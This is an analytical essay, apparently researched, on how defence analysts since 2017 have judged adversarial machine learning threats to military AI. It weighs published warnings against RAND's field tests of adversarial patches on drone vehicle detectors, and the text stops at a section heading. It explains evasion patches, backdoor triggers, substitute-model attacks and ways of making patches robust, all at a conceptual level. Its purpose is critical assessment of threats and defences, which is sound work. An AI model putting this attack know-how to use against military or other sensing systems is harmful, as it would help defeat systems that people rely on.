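# How Defence Analysts Have Judged Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Military AI Since 2017

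## What evasion and poisoning are, and what makes an attack realistic

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attempts to make a machine-learning system err, and of defences against them. Researchers were fooling spam filters in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to fool neural networks, the kind of model behind most modern image recognition. In 2017 researchers introduced the adversarial patch, a printed or painted pattern that makes an image-recognition model err, and the first backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as a common reference, counts more than 11,354 papers on the subject from 2021 to July 2024.

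Over the same years armed forces put large sums into the same kind of model, partly to sort through surveillance footage. Think tanks, UN researchers, NATO science panels and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, have therefore asked whether attacks that work in a laboratory would work against a military system. Their answers differed widely, even within 2022. Alhajjar (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an essay from the US Military Academy at West Point, presented the attacks as a threat to NATO missions. At RAND, a non-profit that does research for the Pentagon, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) found in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* that many of the attacks for hiding objects were infeasible to design and deploy. Some of that gap is real disagreement, but a fair amount comes from people using the same terms to answer different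 questions, so the terms need to be defined first.

### A drone's vehicle detector

Suppose an army wants a drone that finds vehicles. Its engineers gather thousands of aerial photographs, and people draw a box around every vehicle and label its type. The model is a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. When given a photograph, it returns boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. The weights start out random, so the first boxes are meaningless.

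Training fixes that. A formula called the loss turns the mismatch between the model's boxes and the human ones into a single number. For every weight, the training software works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss (the full set of these slopes is the gradient), shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and goes on to the next batch of photographs. Write $\theta$ for the weights, $x$ for a photograph, $y$ for its human labels, $f_\theta(x)$ for the model's output and $L$ for the loss. The engineers want

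$$\min_\theta \ \text{average of } L(f_\theta(x),\, y)$$

over all the photographs. They then try the model on photographs they held back, freeze the weights and load it onto the drone.

An image classifier learns in the same way but gives one label to a whole picture. Most early attacks targeted classifiers, as DARPA noted in *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), its announcement of a four-year programme on defences. Detectors are harder to fool because an attack has to work against many candidate boxes at different scales.

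An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model without changing its weights. The attacker can adapt the calculation used in training to search for a change $\delta$ to an image that raises the loss.

$$\max_{\delta \ \text{small}} \ L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)$$

The laboratory results became famous because the changes were so small that a person looking at the altered photograph still sees a truck. Keeping the change small matters much less in the field. A truck's crew can't adjust single pixels inside the enemy's camera, and they may not care whether the truck looks odd if no human is watching. They can instead use a patch, a visible patterned panel that contains all the change and could go on the truck's roof. If it works, the drone misses the truck (a false negative). Other patterns could make the drone report trucks that aren't there, which wastes the time of whoever checks its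 reports.

A poisoning attack comes earlier, while the engineers are still assembling the training photographs. The attacker slips in altered pictures or false labels, and the training software fits the weights to them as usual. Crude poisoning makes the detector worse at everything, and ordinary accuracy tests usually catch it. A backdoor is subtler. Suppose some of the training photographs show trucks with an orange square on the roof, and the attacker has labelled those trucks as empty ground. The detector learns to find trucks but to report nothing where it sees an orange square. It passes its tests because no test photograph contains the square. To use the backdoor, the enemy then has to paint orange squares on real trucks, so this sort of attack needs access to the training data and later to the scene. Vassilev and colleagues note that no other class of attack in the literature needs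 both.

Evasion and poisoning both work on detectors, at least in research conditions. Drenkow, Fendley and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory put a backdoor into a common object-detection model and developed a method for measuring which factors make a patch succeed (*Adversarial Machine Learning in the Physical Domain*, 2021). There is less evidence of poisoning outside the laboratory. Vassilev and colleagues call such attacks difficult to mount in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. The cases they list are Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, all of which kept learning from data that strangers sent them. An enemy would have no such opening with a drone detector trained once on photographs its owner took, but might have one if the detector was trained on public images.

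### What the attacker knows

The reversed calculation needs the gradient, which an attacker can compute exactly only with the model's weights. In a white-box attack, the attacker starts with full knowledge of the model, including those weights. To attack the drone this way, the enemy must have stolen the model or extracted it from a captured aircraft. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly as a worst case, so a commander can infer little from a high success rate about what a typical enemy will achieve.

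In a query attack, an enemy who cannot see inside the model submits a picture, observes the answer, and keeps adjusting the picture until the answer changes. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 tries. Vassilev and colleagues consider attacks without inside knowledge the most practical kind because they use interfaces already open to ordinary users. That reasoning suits a commercial cloud service but applies poorly to a military drone, which has no public interface. An enemy would probably need a working captured drone, or some way of seeing what the drone reported each time a truck drove under it.

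A blind attack doesn't need even that. The enemy trains a substitute detector on its own photographs, designs the patch to fool the substitute, and hopes it also fools the real one. It often does to some degree, because models trained for the same job tend to have boundaries in similar places. DARPA gave blind attacks particular weight in 2019 because, if they work, keeping the model secret is not enough of a defence.

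Unfortunately the literature has no agreed names for these cases, and "black-box" is the worst offender.

| What the attacker has | Clearest name | DARPA | Zhang and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge, including the weights | White-box | White box | White-box | White-box |
| Can submit inputs and see outputs | Query | Black box | No separate category | Black-box |
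| No access, so builds a substitute | Blind | Blind, or transfer | Black-box | Black-box |

A "black-box" success rate under DARPA's definition applies to an enemy who can practise against the real detector, while one under RAND's definition applies to an enemy who has never had access to it. The shared label doesn't make the two figures comparable. Even RAND's report uses the term inconsistently. When Zhang and colleagues describe a published attack on speaker recognition, they explain "black box" as meaning that the attack uses only queries. It is safer to rely on a report's description of what the attacker could do than on the label.

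Real enemies will often have partial knowledge of the system they attack. They might know what type of network the drone uses, or have some of its training photographs. In its taxonomy, NIST calls these cases gray-box.

### How the attack arrives

An attack delivered physically changes the scene or signal that a sensor records, as the patterned panel on the truck does. One delivered digitally changes data already inside the system, such as video that an intruder edits on its way from the drone to the ground station.

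Most early research studied digital attacks, as DARPA pointed out in 2019 when it called physical attacks "of prime importance to real systems". A physical attack has to work despite the viewing distance, the angle, the light and the limits of the camera, and the drone's operator chooses several of these. A digital attack avoids these constraints but first needs access to the network. That requirement raises doubts about how realistic the academic work is, because an enemy who is already inside has other options. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that, given such access, ordinary cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical ones. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter in a study of how the US Air Force should test its AI, likewise treats strong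 cyber defence as the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks.

Digital tampering can still do harm. An intruder who edits trucks out of a video feed may go unnoticed for weeks, whereas blacking out the feed would reveal the intrusion. Zhang and colleagues accept that an intruder could tamper subtly and stay in the network. They left digital delivery out of their assessment because it depends on a cyberattack, so RAND's verdict doesn't cover every attack on military AI. In a note, they describe digital delivery as a large attack surface.

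### Four claims in one sentence

"Adversarial attacks are a threat to military AI" can mean at least four things, and many of the assessments slide between them. With the drone they come apart easily:

- A weakness exists. Somebody has shown that a certain pattern makes a certain detector miss trucks. One good demonstration settles this for that detector.
- An enemy could exploit it in the field. This is operational feasibility. The truck's crew would need a pattern designed on what their side really knows about the detector, at a bearable cost, and it would have to go on working through dust and rain at whatever height the drone flies.
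- Doing so would change a military outcome. A missed truck matters only if no radar, later video frame or human analyst picks it up, and if somebody would have acted on the sighting.
- Money should be spent on it now. That depends on what a defence costs, how long it takes to build and what else the money could buy.

Laboratory papers mostly show that a weakness exists. The little evidence available from real attackers suggests that feasibility is a separate matter. Vassilev and colleagues recount a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 as adversarial. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images rather than solving an optimisation problem. People do therefore try to fool deployed systems, but an enemy trying to fool the drone may use a camouflage net and never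 bother with a mathematically designed patch. Phishing is very different from combat, however, and an attacker can change a web page and try again at almost no cost.

Nor does each claim depend on the one before it. An official could doubt that any enemy can use patches today and still fund research, because defences take years to develop and attacks improve. Another could believe that patches work and refuse to fund it, because netting hides trucks just as well and the army already has to deal with netting.

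An argument goes wrong when its author establishes one claim and assumes the others. A 2019 report from the Belfer Center, a policy research centre at Harvard, began with the example of a self-driving car that reads a stop sign as a green light because of tape on the sign. It then named the military among the areas most immediately affected and proposed "AI Security Compliance" programmes. The tape example supports the existence of a weakness in one kind of vision system, but justifying a compliance programme for armies also takes evidence about enemies, missions and costs.

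Zhang and colleagues offer a checklist that separates most of these issues. For a given system, they would ask whether the enemy wants to interfere with it, what the enemy could plausibly do, what that would require of the enemy, and what countermeasures would require of the defender, all in light of how well the mission needs the system to perform. NIST's taxonomy defines risk as the extent of a threat together with the severity of the outcome, but it does not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the use.

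### What kind of document is talking about the threat

The assessments differ in purpose as much as in conclusion, and the purpose limits what each can prove.

A funding announcement exists to attract research proposals, so it naturally dwells on what nobody has solved. DARPA's 2019 text is good evidence of how open the technical problem looked to a well-informed agency. On military exposure it is close to silent by design: it calls the programme basic research and puts attacks on military systems, and any extension to military datasets, out of scope. (DARPA's two justifications, building defences in 2019 and measuring the danger in 2025, belong to different programmes.)

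The Office of the Secretary of Defense commissioned RAND's report and helped shape the question it answers. The report carries more weight on feasibility than anything else from these years, because the team tested whether attacks could be carried out in the field and described the tests in enough detail for others to dispute them. But the client advised on which three types of sensor to consider, and its preference was one reason the team studied only attacks that hide things and left decoys for later. The team finished in August 2021, and the report came out in December 2022 after a security review, so its findings cover the techniques of 2021.

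NATO science panels usually produce symposium papers, in which one team reports its findings to specialists. These papers can be strong on narrow technical points, such as how well a patch works at a given distance, but they seldom address what the result would mean for a campaign, and they represent their authors' views rather than the alliance's. UN research reports are usually written for diplomats discussing rules for military AI. They draw mostly on published work, so they add little new evidence that an attack is feasible. They are more useful on consequences, including legal ones that engineers tend to leave out.

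Alhajjar's *A Threat to NATO Missions* (2022) is an opinion essay. It appeared in the journal of the Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), a NATO-accredited body in Germany, and in the advance reading for the centre's 2022 conference. It shows what a specialist thought officers should worry about, but despite its title, it isn't a NATO finding. The centre's later guide, *The JAPCC AI Handbook* (Chochtoulas, Nayyar and colleagues, 2026), carries a disclaimer that the text does not represent NATO's opinions or policies, and the 2022 essay deserves the same caution.

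## The general warning: any learning system can be fooled, so an enemy will fool it

The commonest warning about military AI needs very little military information. It takes a fact about machine learning, adds a fact about war, and concludes that armies are in danger. Alhajjar's 2022 essay is a good specimen because it is short and takes most of the steps in the open. Laid out in order, with one step that other writers argue more fully, the reasoning goes:

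1. A small crafted change to the input can make any current model err.
2. Defences against such changes keep failing.
3. A wartime enemy has the motive to craft them, the time to do it, and control of the ground that the sensors look at.
4. So an enemy will attack military systems this way.

Alhajjar calls the threat "tangible" and says military systems will "invariably" face an opponent with the time, energy and ability to build these attacks. His evidence is a list of demonstrations, all civilian. One image classifier detected objects in random noise, and another labelled a school bus an ostrich. Game-playing programs failed when someone slightly changed the rules, and a few pieces of tape could send a self-driving car into the wrong lane or past a stop sign. The game-playing example involved no crafted input and mostly shows that such programs cope badly with novelty.

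He writes that examples of the danger in defence are "abundant", but the ones he gives are hypothetical. An autonomous weapon might mistake friendly vehicles for enemy ones, or a system might mistake a bomb or fighter jet for a rock or a bird. The only example with a source concerns spam filters, and the source dates from 2010.

### Where the wording came from

Alhajjar's words "tangible" and "invariably" come from David Danks's *How Adversarial Attacks Could Destabilize Military AI Systems* (2020), an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Danks, then a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote it for a project at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Alhajjar's essay reproduces several of its sentences almost word for word. It credits Danks in two endnotes but uses no quotation marks, so a reader could easily take it for a second, independent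 judgment. Alhajjar also published a near-identical article with AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, so someone counting expert warnings could count this one three times.

The copying also lost some of the original's caution. Danks conceded that building an attack takes "significant effort", and he thought attacks on military AI likely but "not necessarily destabilizing", because the tricks that fool a model rarely fool a person. A human who stayed involved could, he hoped, spot the attack. But he added that surveillance systems take in far more data than people can check, and that some do part of their processing on the sensor and may not keep the original image for an analyst to examine.

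Alhajjar keeps the advice about humans but drops the word "hopefully", the point about effort and the whole surveillance exception. He is more alarmed than Danks about the attack and more relaxed about the remedy. This makes his analysis weaker, though it seems like a stronger warning to readers who readily agree with such warnings. The exception he left out covers the previous section's example of a drone that looks for vehicles.

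### Earlier warnings, with less of the enemy in them

Three years before Danks, JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, made a narrower claim in *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence*, its January 2017 review of AI for the Defense Department. Its main worry, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (2017), was that progress in AI had not systematically addressed several engineering properties, including reliability, maintainability, fragility and "attackability". JASON doubted that engineers could verify such systems by their usual methods, and saw this as a potential roadblock to military use, especially in lethal systems. In the quoted passages, JASON treats attackability as one of several unsolved engineering problems and does not forecast what an enemy would do.

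In 2018 Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, went further in *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage*. He wrote it after Google, under pressure from its staff, decided to leave Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-footage programme. He advised armed forces to avoid any machine learning exposed to enemy input until researchers understand the attacks better and can defend against them. This would rule out its use in target selection, fire control and most intelligence work, but still allow it in logistics, maintenance and cyber defence. His main example was a turtle with markings that caused image-recognition software to classify it as a rifle.

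This position is easier to defend than the later warnings because it depends only on the premise that an enemy might exploit the weakness. But it gives up most of what armies want the technology for. As the headline of ITPro's *Systems 'attacking each other by accident' the greatest risk of military AI* correctly reported, Eckersley worried most about accidental conflict between automated systems, which can happen without an enemy tricking them.

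Eckersley thanked Paul Scharre of CNAS for comments on the paper. In *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Scharre (2019) considered more broadly where military AI might endanger international peace. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, an article on the law of war, quotes his line that a hacker could "usurp control of an autonomous weapon and redirect it". That describes a cyberattack on the weapon's computer. The article distinguishes this from tricks like the turtle, where it is much less clear who controls the weapon, so the line is poor support for a claim about patterned panels.

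### What the demonstrations establish

The best evidence that attacks take little effort is in Lohn's *Hacking AI* (2020), a primer for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Lohn took a photograph of Healy Hall, a grand Georgetown building, which a common classifier labelled a castle with 85.8 percent confidence. After changes too slight for a person to notice easily, the classifier labelled it a triceratops with 99.9 percent confidence. He wrote many versions of the attack in an afternoon, each with no more than 20 lines of code and each running in about a second.

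But Lohn had an exact copy of the model, which made this a white-box attack, and he changed the image file directly, so the pattern didn't have to work when photographed by a camera. He acknowledges the first point, comparing his position to that of someone who has recovered a crashed spy drone. Without the copy, he expects that the doctored picture would still fool many other classifiers, though getting them to label it a triceratops would be harder. This difference matters in war because an army hiding a truck can use any mistake that stops the drone from reporting it, while an army that wants its enemy to fire on a school needs a specific mistake.

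Physical demonstrations come closer to the military case. The turtle's makers wrote, in a passage that Best Practice AI quotes, that the problem had until then been "largely a theoretical concern", because ordinary adversarial images stop working when the camera angle and light change. They designed the turtle to work despite such changes. It shows that a physical object can carry an attack, but not how well a painted truck would fool a drone.

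Lohn and Comiter agree that an altered stop sign can fool a car's classifier, but they disagree about how much danger this poses. In *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a Belfer Center report in which the car sees a green light, Comiter (2019) claims that $1.50 worth of tape at the largest intersections would cripple a city's transport. In Lohn's example, a sticker makes the car read the sign as a 45 mph speed limit, but he also considers the rest of the car's information. A car that uses lasers to watch for cross-traffic, knows that intersections usually have stop signs and notices other cars stopping may well stop anyway, and then the risk "can remain low".

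Analysts divide in the same way over the claim that defences keep failing. Those who make it have a strong case about the models themselves. Comiter points out that the weakness comes from how the models learn, so there is no faulty line of code to patch. Lohn compares defence to a game of whack-a-mole. A defence that stops attackers who limit the average change per pixel may do nothing against those who limit the largest change. Retraining a model also takes more resources than finding a new attack, and in 2020 Lohn judged that defenders "appear to be losing".

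The record of broken defences covers attempts to make a model immune to attack. Lohn expects robustness to come from the system around the model, through redundant components and people who can step in. The record doesn't show that those measures fail too, although Lohn warns that attackers can sometimes compromise several parts at once or find a single point of failure.

### What a wartime enemy adds

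Danks's point about ground is fair, because armies most want robots where it is too dangerous to send soldiers, and the enemy tends to control those places. But "invariably" is too strong. The military uses that Alhajjar lists include scheduling maintenance for US Air Force planes, which happens in hangars the enemy does not control, and analysing US Army shipping requests. Computer vision in Iraq and Syria fits the argument better, but Alhajjar reports no attack there.

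Control of the ground also tells an enemy nothing about the model. This is where Comiter is most useful, because he gives specific military reasons to think that an enemy could find out:

- Armies lose equipment. Comiter expects the capture of drones and other systems to be routine, and weak battlefield communications push designers to run the model on the aircraft itself, where a captor can get at it.
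- Military training data is expensive, so different branches will share it. Stealing one dataset could help an enemy design attacks on every system trained with it, and tampering with it could affect them all.
- People outside the armed forces may prepare the data. Comiter cites reporting that Google hired gig workers to label images for Project Maven.
- Sometimes the enemy owns the subject matter. A system that identifies enemy aircraft by radar has to learn their signatures, and the enemy can record its own aircraft whenever it likes, without stealing anything.

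The radar case is the cleverest of these because even perfect secrecy by the defender wouldn't prevent it. It gives the enemy data to build a substitute model, which makes a blind attack possible. It is still unknown whether that attack would work on the real system, and Comiter reports no test.

Comiter argues that attacks are practical by comparing them to deepfakes, which also began as difficult research before someone packaged the method in an app and amateurs used it on home computers. He thinks that turning existing attack tools into a one-click product would be "a weekend project". He may be right, but a person making a deepfake can watch the result and try again until it looks right. His other example, an app that tests pictures against a content filter, relies on the kind of public interface that a military drone lacks. The comparison suggests that attackers would not need expertise,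 but it does little to show that they could get the access they need to test their attacks on a military system.

### The warning in 2025

*Adversarial AI Concerns in Air Warfare Platforms* (Singh, 2025) is a useful test of whether military evidence had accumulated by then, because Singh is a retired Indian air marshal writing for an air power journal. He takes much of his account of the weakness from Comiter, including the stop sign that becomes a green light, and cites the AFCEA version of Alhajjar's essay for military examples. He asks readers to "visualise" a weapon that mistakes fighter aircraft for birds, or a playground crowd for armoured personnel carriers. The closest he comes to a real incident is the 2023 story of a US Air Force drone that killed its operator. He wonders whether it was an adversarial attack, then notes that the story was denied.

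Even Singh's technical evidence is old. He writes that "as of now" nobody has designed a defence that withstands a wide variety of attacks, but he cites a blog post from February 2019. Unlike many who repeat the general warning, he reports RAND's contrary finding, and he answers that one cannot be complacent about a developing technology.

He also passes on an idea that most of the older warnings lack. Deceiving a commander's AI once may be enough to make him doubt it from then on, and if he double-checks everything, he loses the speed he bought the system for. If that is right, an attack with a low success rate could still be worthwhile. *Adversarial Attacks*, a short piece on Canadian defence AI, makes a similar argument from a civilian demonstration in which a model mistook a washing machine for a safe or a loudspeaker. It applies the same idea to a weapon system disguised as a community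 centre. On this account, isolated cases can probably be caught, and the main worry is that a large number over time would erode trust in intelligence. This is a good argument about consequences, but somebody still needs to show that the first deception works.

In *Understanding Adversarial AI*, written for an Australian defence education site, Arif (2025) extends the warning to radar, sonar and underwater drones. Arif says emerging technologies were used in three recent conflicts, between Russia and Ukraine, India and Pakistan, and Iran and Israel, but describes no adversarial attack in any of them. Arif writes that adversarial AI "if weaponised" will complicate such flashpoints, which makes it a future threat. Arif later mentions the increasing frequency of attacks but cites no case or source.

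Other restatements extend the warning to more kinds of systems. The European Leadership Network's *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* includes conventional systems with indirect links to nuclear decisions, and says enemies "may already be working" on exploiting the flaws. The AI Now Institute's *She's investigating the safety and security of AI weapons systems*, a notice about the safety researcher Heidy Khlaaf, applies the warning to large language models, which adversaries might hijack to influence military decisions. These models are newer and have their own weaknesses, so evidence about painted trucks will neither confirm nor refute the warning about them.

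Analysts have used invented battles to illustrate the argument for years. *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning* (Waltzman and Szayna, 2019), a submission to the US National Security Commission on AI, began with an imaginary American tank brigade whose targeting system relied on scout drones. Such scenarios are reasonable illustrations, but six years of them are not enough to establish the argument.

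The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence against the threat. Comiter argues that an enemy with a working attack would use it rarely, to keep the other side from noticing, and that the victim might put the failure down to ordinary error. Armies also don't publish their failures. Reports would therefore be roughly as scarce if attacks were rare and well hidden as if nobody attempted them.

### From "can" to "will"

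The argument does not justify its step from a weakness to an attack that works in the field. The laboratory work supports the claim that for any current model some harmful change $\delta$ exists, but it does not follow that an enemy with plenty of time can find it.

Some arithmetic shows how much room there is between the two. Given that an enemy tries, let $p$ be the chance that one attempt changes what a commander does:

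$$p = P(\text{knows enough}) \times P(\text{works in the field}) \times P(\text{nobody catches it})$$

Each factor is conditional on the enemy having succeeded at the earlier ones. If all three are set at one half for illustration, $p$ is one in eight. Repeated attempts improve the enemy's odds. The chance that at least one of $n$ independent attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^n$, or about 74 percent after ten. But ten painted trucks under the same detector aren't independent. If the enemy has misjudged the detector, it may spot the whole column, and in the extreme case where all ten attempts succeed or fail together, the chance stays at one in eight. The shared datasets that worry Comiter would link the outcomes for whole fleets in the same way. This suggests an attack that is hard to carry out but very damaging if it succeeds, rather than one that armies will "invariably" meet.

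Lohn argues more carefully than most from the claim that learning systems can be fooled to the claim that enemies will fool them. He reasons that attackers have often exploited the weaknesses of ordinary computer systems, so they will probably exploit those of learning systems too. This inference is reasonable, although hackers get quick feedback that a truck's crew would lack. Lohn himself writes that the difficulty of delivering an attack, and of making it do the intended harm, will vary from case to case. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review by Gilmer and others (2018), which found many of the threat models in the research literature unrealistic or contrived.

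An enemy also has other ways to deceive. Comiter opens his technical explanation with the inflatable tanks that the Allies set out in England before D-Day to mislead German reconnaissance. The story is good evidence that armies will go to great trouble to fool whoever studies the photographs, and that they can do it without knowing anything about neural networks. Comiter would answer that a few stray marks are cheaper than a balloon the size of a tank. That is true if the marks work, but a commander can't tell by looking at them whether they will, as he can with a balloon.

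### Waiting for proof

Analysts who give this warning have a good reply to those who want a confirmed case before acting. Comiter observes that the United States is unlikely to gain battlefield experience of these attacks until it is at war with an advanced adversary, so waiting for a confirmed case means suffering losses first. The reply is stronger if, as Comiter suggests, an enemy saves its attack for a moment of extreme importance. There would then be no smaller attacks to serve as a warning, and the first confirmed case could be among the worst.

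The argument that "we won't know until it's too late" answers the demand for battlefield proof, but it gives no reason to think an attack is more likely, and it applies equally to any weapon that nobody has yet used. A defence ministry with a fixed budget has to rank adversarial attacks against jamming, decoys and camouflage netting, and the same argument holds to some degree for new versions of all three.

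Comiter wants the armed forces to develop attacks and test them on their own systems before an enemy does. Such trials can show in peacetime whether a pattern still hides a truck once it is painted on and the truck is driven outdoors and seen from the air, though they can't reveal what an enemy intends. Lohn, who wrote the CSET warning, also co-wrote with six others the RAND report that tested attacks in practice and expressed much less concern.

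## RAND's tests of whether attacks could be carried out in the field

Zhang and colleagues tried to supply the evidence that the general warning lacks. They attacked an image classifier, used a drone to film a Jeep with printed patches on its roof, added simulated reflectors to radar images, and altered recordings of people talking. They concluded that attacks meant to hide things from AI pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies, but they are inconsistent about how much less. In a description at the back they call such attacks "operationally infeasible to design and deploy", while in the recommendations they write "infeasible in most cases", which fits the experiments better, and warn that this could change.

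### The scenario

All the tests are set in one imagined near-future operation, in which American forces (Blue) are looking for a valuable asset that the enemy (Red) wants to keep hidden. Blue uses cameras, imaging radar, and receivers that intercept voice communications. People can study only a small share of the material collected, so AI models search it, another program combines their findings, and people check what that program reports. A missed detection is serious because nobody looks at material the AI hasn't flagged.

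Some of the assumptions favour Red, which knows that Blue relies on AI and, in the Jeep test, has a copy of Blue's model. A failed attack in that test is therefore more informative than it would be if Red had no such knowledge. Other assumptions favour Blue, since Red has to work physically, with paint, reflectors or an altered radio signal. Zhang and colleagues also assume that at least one of Blue's three kinds of sensor detects the asset in some capacity. That nearly assumes Blue's success, although a single detection only helps if the program that combines the sensors' results doesn't discard it.

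### How much the attacker has to know

Academic papers usually assume that the attacker knows either everything about the target system or nothing. Zhang and colleagues tested the cases in between. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of about 60,000 tiny pictures (32 pixels by 32) divided evenly among ten kinds of object, and it labelled 73 percent of new pictures correctly. They then attacked it with one of the simplest methods, which changes every pixel slightly in whichever direction raises the loss. When the attacker did not have the network, it used a substitute to work out those changes.

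| What Red knows about Blue's model | Blue's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| Training data and network design | 10% |
| Network design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Random guessing among ten kinds of object would be 10 percent accurate, so even the attacker with no knowledge of the model pushed its accuracy most of the way down to chance. Total secrecy saved Blue ten percentage points of accuracy. This result fits poorly with the report's main explanation, that attacks are hard partly because they require so much knowledge. Zhang and colleagues advise Blue to protect its weights and training data, but they concede in a note that revealing such details gave Red only a minor advantage here.

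The RAND researchers suspected that the blind attack did well because CIFAR-10 pictures are so alike that Red's substitute was bound to resemble Blue's model. To check, they blurred Red's training pictures. Blue's accuracy rose only from 18 to 20 percent, but blurring is a mild change compared with the difference between two armies' photographs. Red's guess about Blue's network was probably only slightly wrong, too. The main text gives Blue's network 64 "hidden layers" and Red's 32, but a note describes a three-layer network, so the numbers more likely refer to its width.

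I would therefore read little into the exact figures, and Zhang and colleagues ask the Pentagon to repeat the exercise on the models it uses. The test does show that secrecy can't be assumed to stop an attack. It doesn't show whether an attack could be delivered in the field, because Red could alter every pixel of the file.

RAND also tested two defences. In the first, Blue splits its training data into several parts, trains a separate model on each, and switches models if a spy steals the one in use. Red's white-box attack then becomes a blind one, but each model is weaker because it has less training data. Under the same blind attack, models trained on a third of the data scored 10 to 12 percent, while a model trained on all of it scored 18 percent. The second defence scrambles the pixels in a way that Red can't easily copy. This weakened the attacks but also cut the model's ordinary accuracy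 by 20 percent, because these networks recognise objects from patterns among neighbouring pixels.

### The Jeep in the desert

For the camera test, the team drove a Jeep Wrangler around a property in the Californian desert while a hired photographer followed it with a drone. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) give the fullest account in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, a technical paper by five of the report's seven authors. The team collected 22 video sequences, mostly from 400 feet. Sun glare off the Jeep, the dust it kicked up and the trees that hid it from view made conditions hard for both the detector and the patch.

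The detectors were versions of Faster R-CNN, a widely used public model. The team trained one on satellite images, one on aerial photographs of cars, and one on earlier RAND drone pictures of a Humvee in the desert. They designed the patches with full knowledge of these models.

This kind of patch fills its own area with false detections and draws the detector away from real objects nearby. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that attaching one to the Jeep is not a practical way to hide it, because the false detections would cluster exactly where the Jeep was. They did it so that the patch would appear against many backgrounds, and they also laid patches on the ground along the route.

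Before testing outdoors, RAND's researchers digitally pasted the patches into images. They measured average precision, which rises when a detector finds objects and falls when it makes false reports, and average recall, which is roughly the share of real objects found. Both are given here on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Detector trained on | Precision, no patch | Precision, large patch | Recall, no patch | Recall, large patch |
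|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 5 | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| Aerial photographs of cars | 45 | 0 | 62 | 1 |
| Drone pictures of a Humvee | 71 | 2 | 77 | 73 |

Zhang and colleagues say in summary that digital attacks reduced detection rates to nearly zero for all three models. This is true of precision, but the Humvee detector still found almost as many Humvees as before, while also producing many false detections. Its recall of 73 may understate the harm from the patch, because recall also counts low-confidence boxes that a working system might discard. The satellite detector scored close to zero even before any attack, against 22 for the baseline model that the dataset's organisers released. Only the car detector worked reasonably well before the attack and then largely stopped detecting cars, and even there a patch of random colours cut recall to 38 just by covering things up.

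The patches failed outdoors, although the two accounts describe the failure differently. Zhang and colleagues report that the patches interfered with the detectors from about 100 feet, where the models boxed the Jeep as two objects instead of one, and that the effect vanished higher up because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Hartnett and colleagues write that they were "unable to identify a single frame in which the patches worked as intended". Both accounts can be true, since the patches were not meant to split the Jeep in two. Neither account reports that the patches hid the Jeep at any height, and a report of two vehicles would still lead a person to look.

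The team checked whether the patches themselves were faulty. Phone photographs of the printed patches, taken close up, still produced false detections, and patches pasted digitally into the desert footage also worked. Scale was therefore the most likely cause of the failure. Each pixel in the satellite images covers 30 centimetres of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide corresponds to a sheet 48 metres across. The team printed it on paper four feet wide, about 40 times smaller. In a digital trial, shrinking either the patch or the picture around it to 89.5 percent of its size removed the effect.

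An attacker can reduce this sort of fragility by repeatedly resizing, rotating and brightening the patch at random while designing it, so that the final pattern works on average across all those conditions. This technique produced the turtle that passed for a rifle. RAND used it on only one patch and varied only the size, between half and double. It didn't help, but the range may have been too narrow, and Hartnett and colleagues accept that fuller use might have made the attacks stronger. They suspect that even vastly greater resources wouldn't produce a patch that works across a wide range of conditions. They label this "conjecture", but the same idea appears without that label in the report for the Pentagon.

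### Does a patch have to be as big as a football field?

Zhang and colleagues argue that Red would need patches at least the size of football fields, which are too large for moving vehicles. Their reasoning can be reconstructed by scaling up a smaller pattern. With the same camera, a four-foot pattern that the drone can just resolve from 100 feet would have to be 1,000 feet across to look the same from 25,000 feet, an altitude RAND uses for comparison.

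But a reconnaissance aircraft doesn't carry the same camera. The attack depends on how many pixels the pattern fills, and if Blue zooms in until a truck is large enough to recognise, a patch on the truck's roof also gets larger in the image. The football-field estimate applies to detectors that can identify a vehicle from very few pixels. RAND recommends that Blue build such a detector if it can afford only one, because it would force Red to use absurdly large patches. That seems like good advice, but a recommendation about what Blue should build isn't evidence about the detectors it already has.

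A study from IQT Labs, part of a non-profit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, gives some reason to doubt the general claim. In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) designed 24 patches that covered between 12 and 30 percent of a vehicle and pasted them into drone photographs where the typical labelled object was 34 pixels across. The patches lowered his detector's score, which penalises both misses and false reports, from 55 to an average of 38, and the best patch lowered it to 25. Van Etten did not print the patches or film them in sunlight, so his results don't overturn the Jeep result, but they do suggest that a small patch on a small vehicle can carry enough of the pattern to affect detection.

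### One detection every 3.3 seconds

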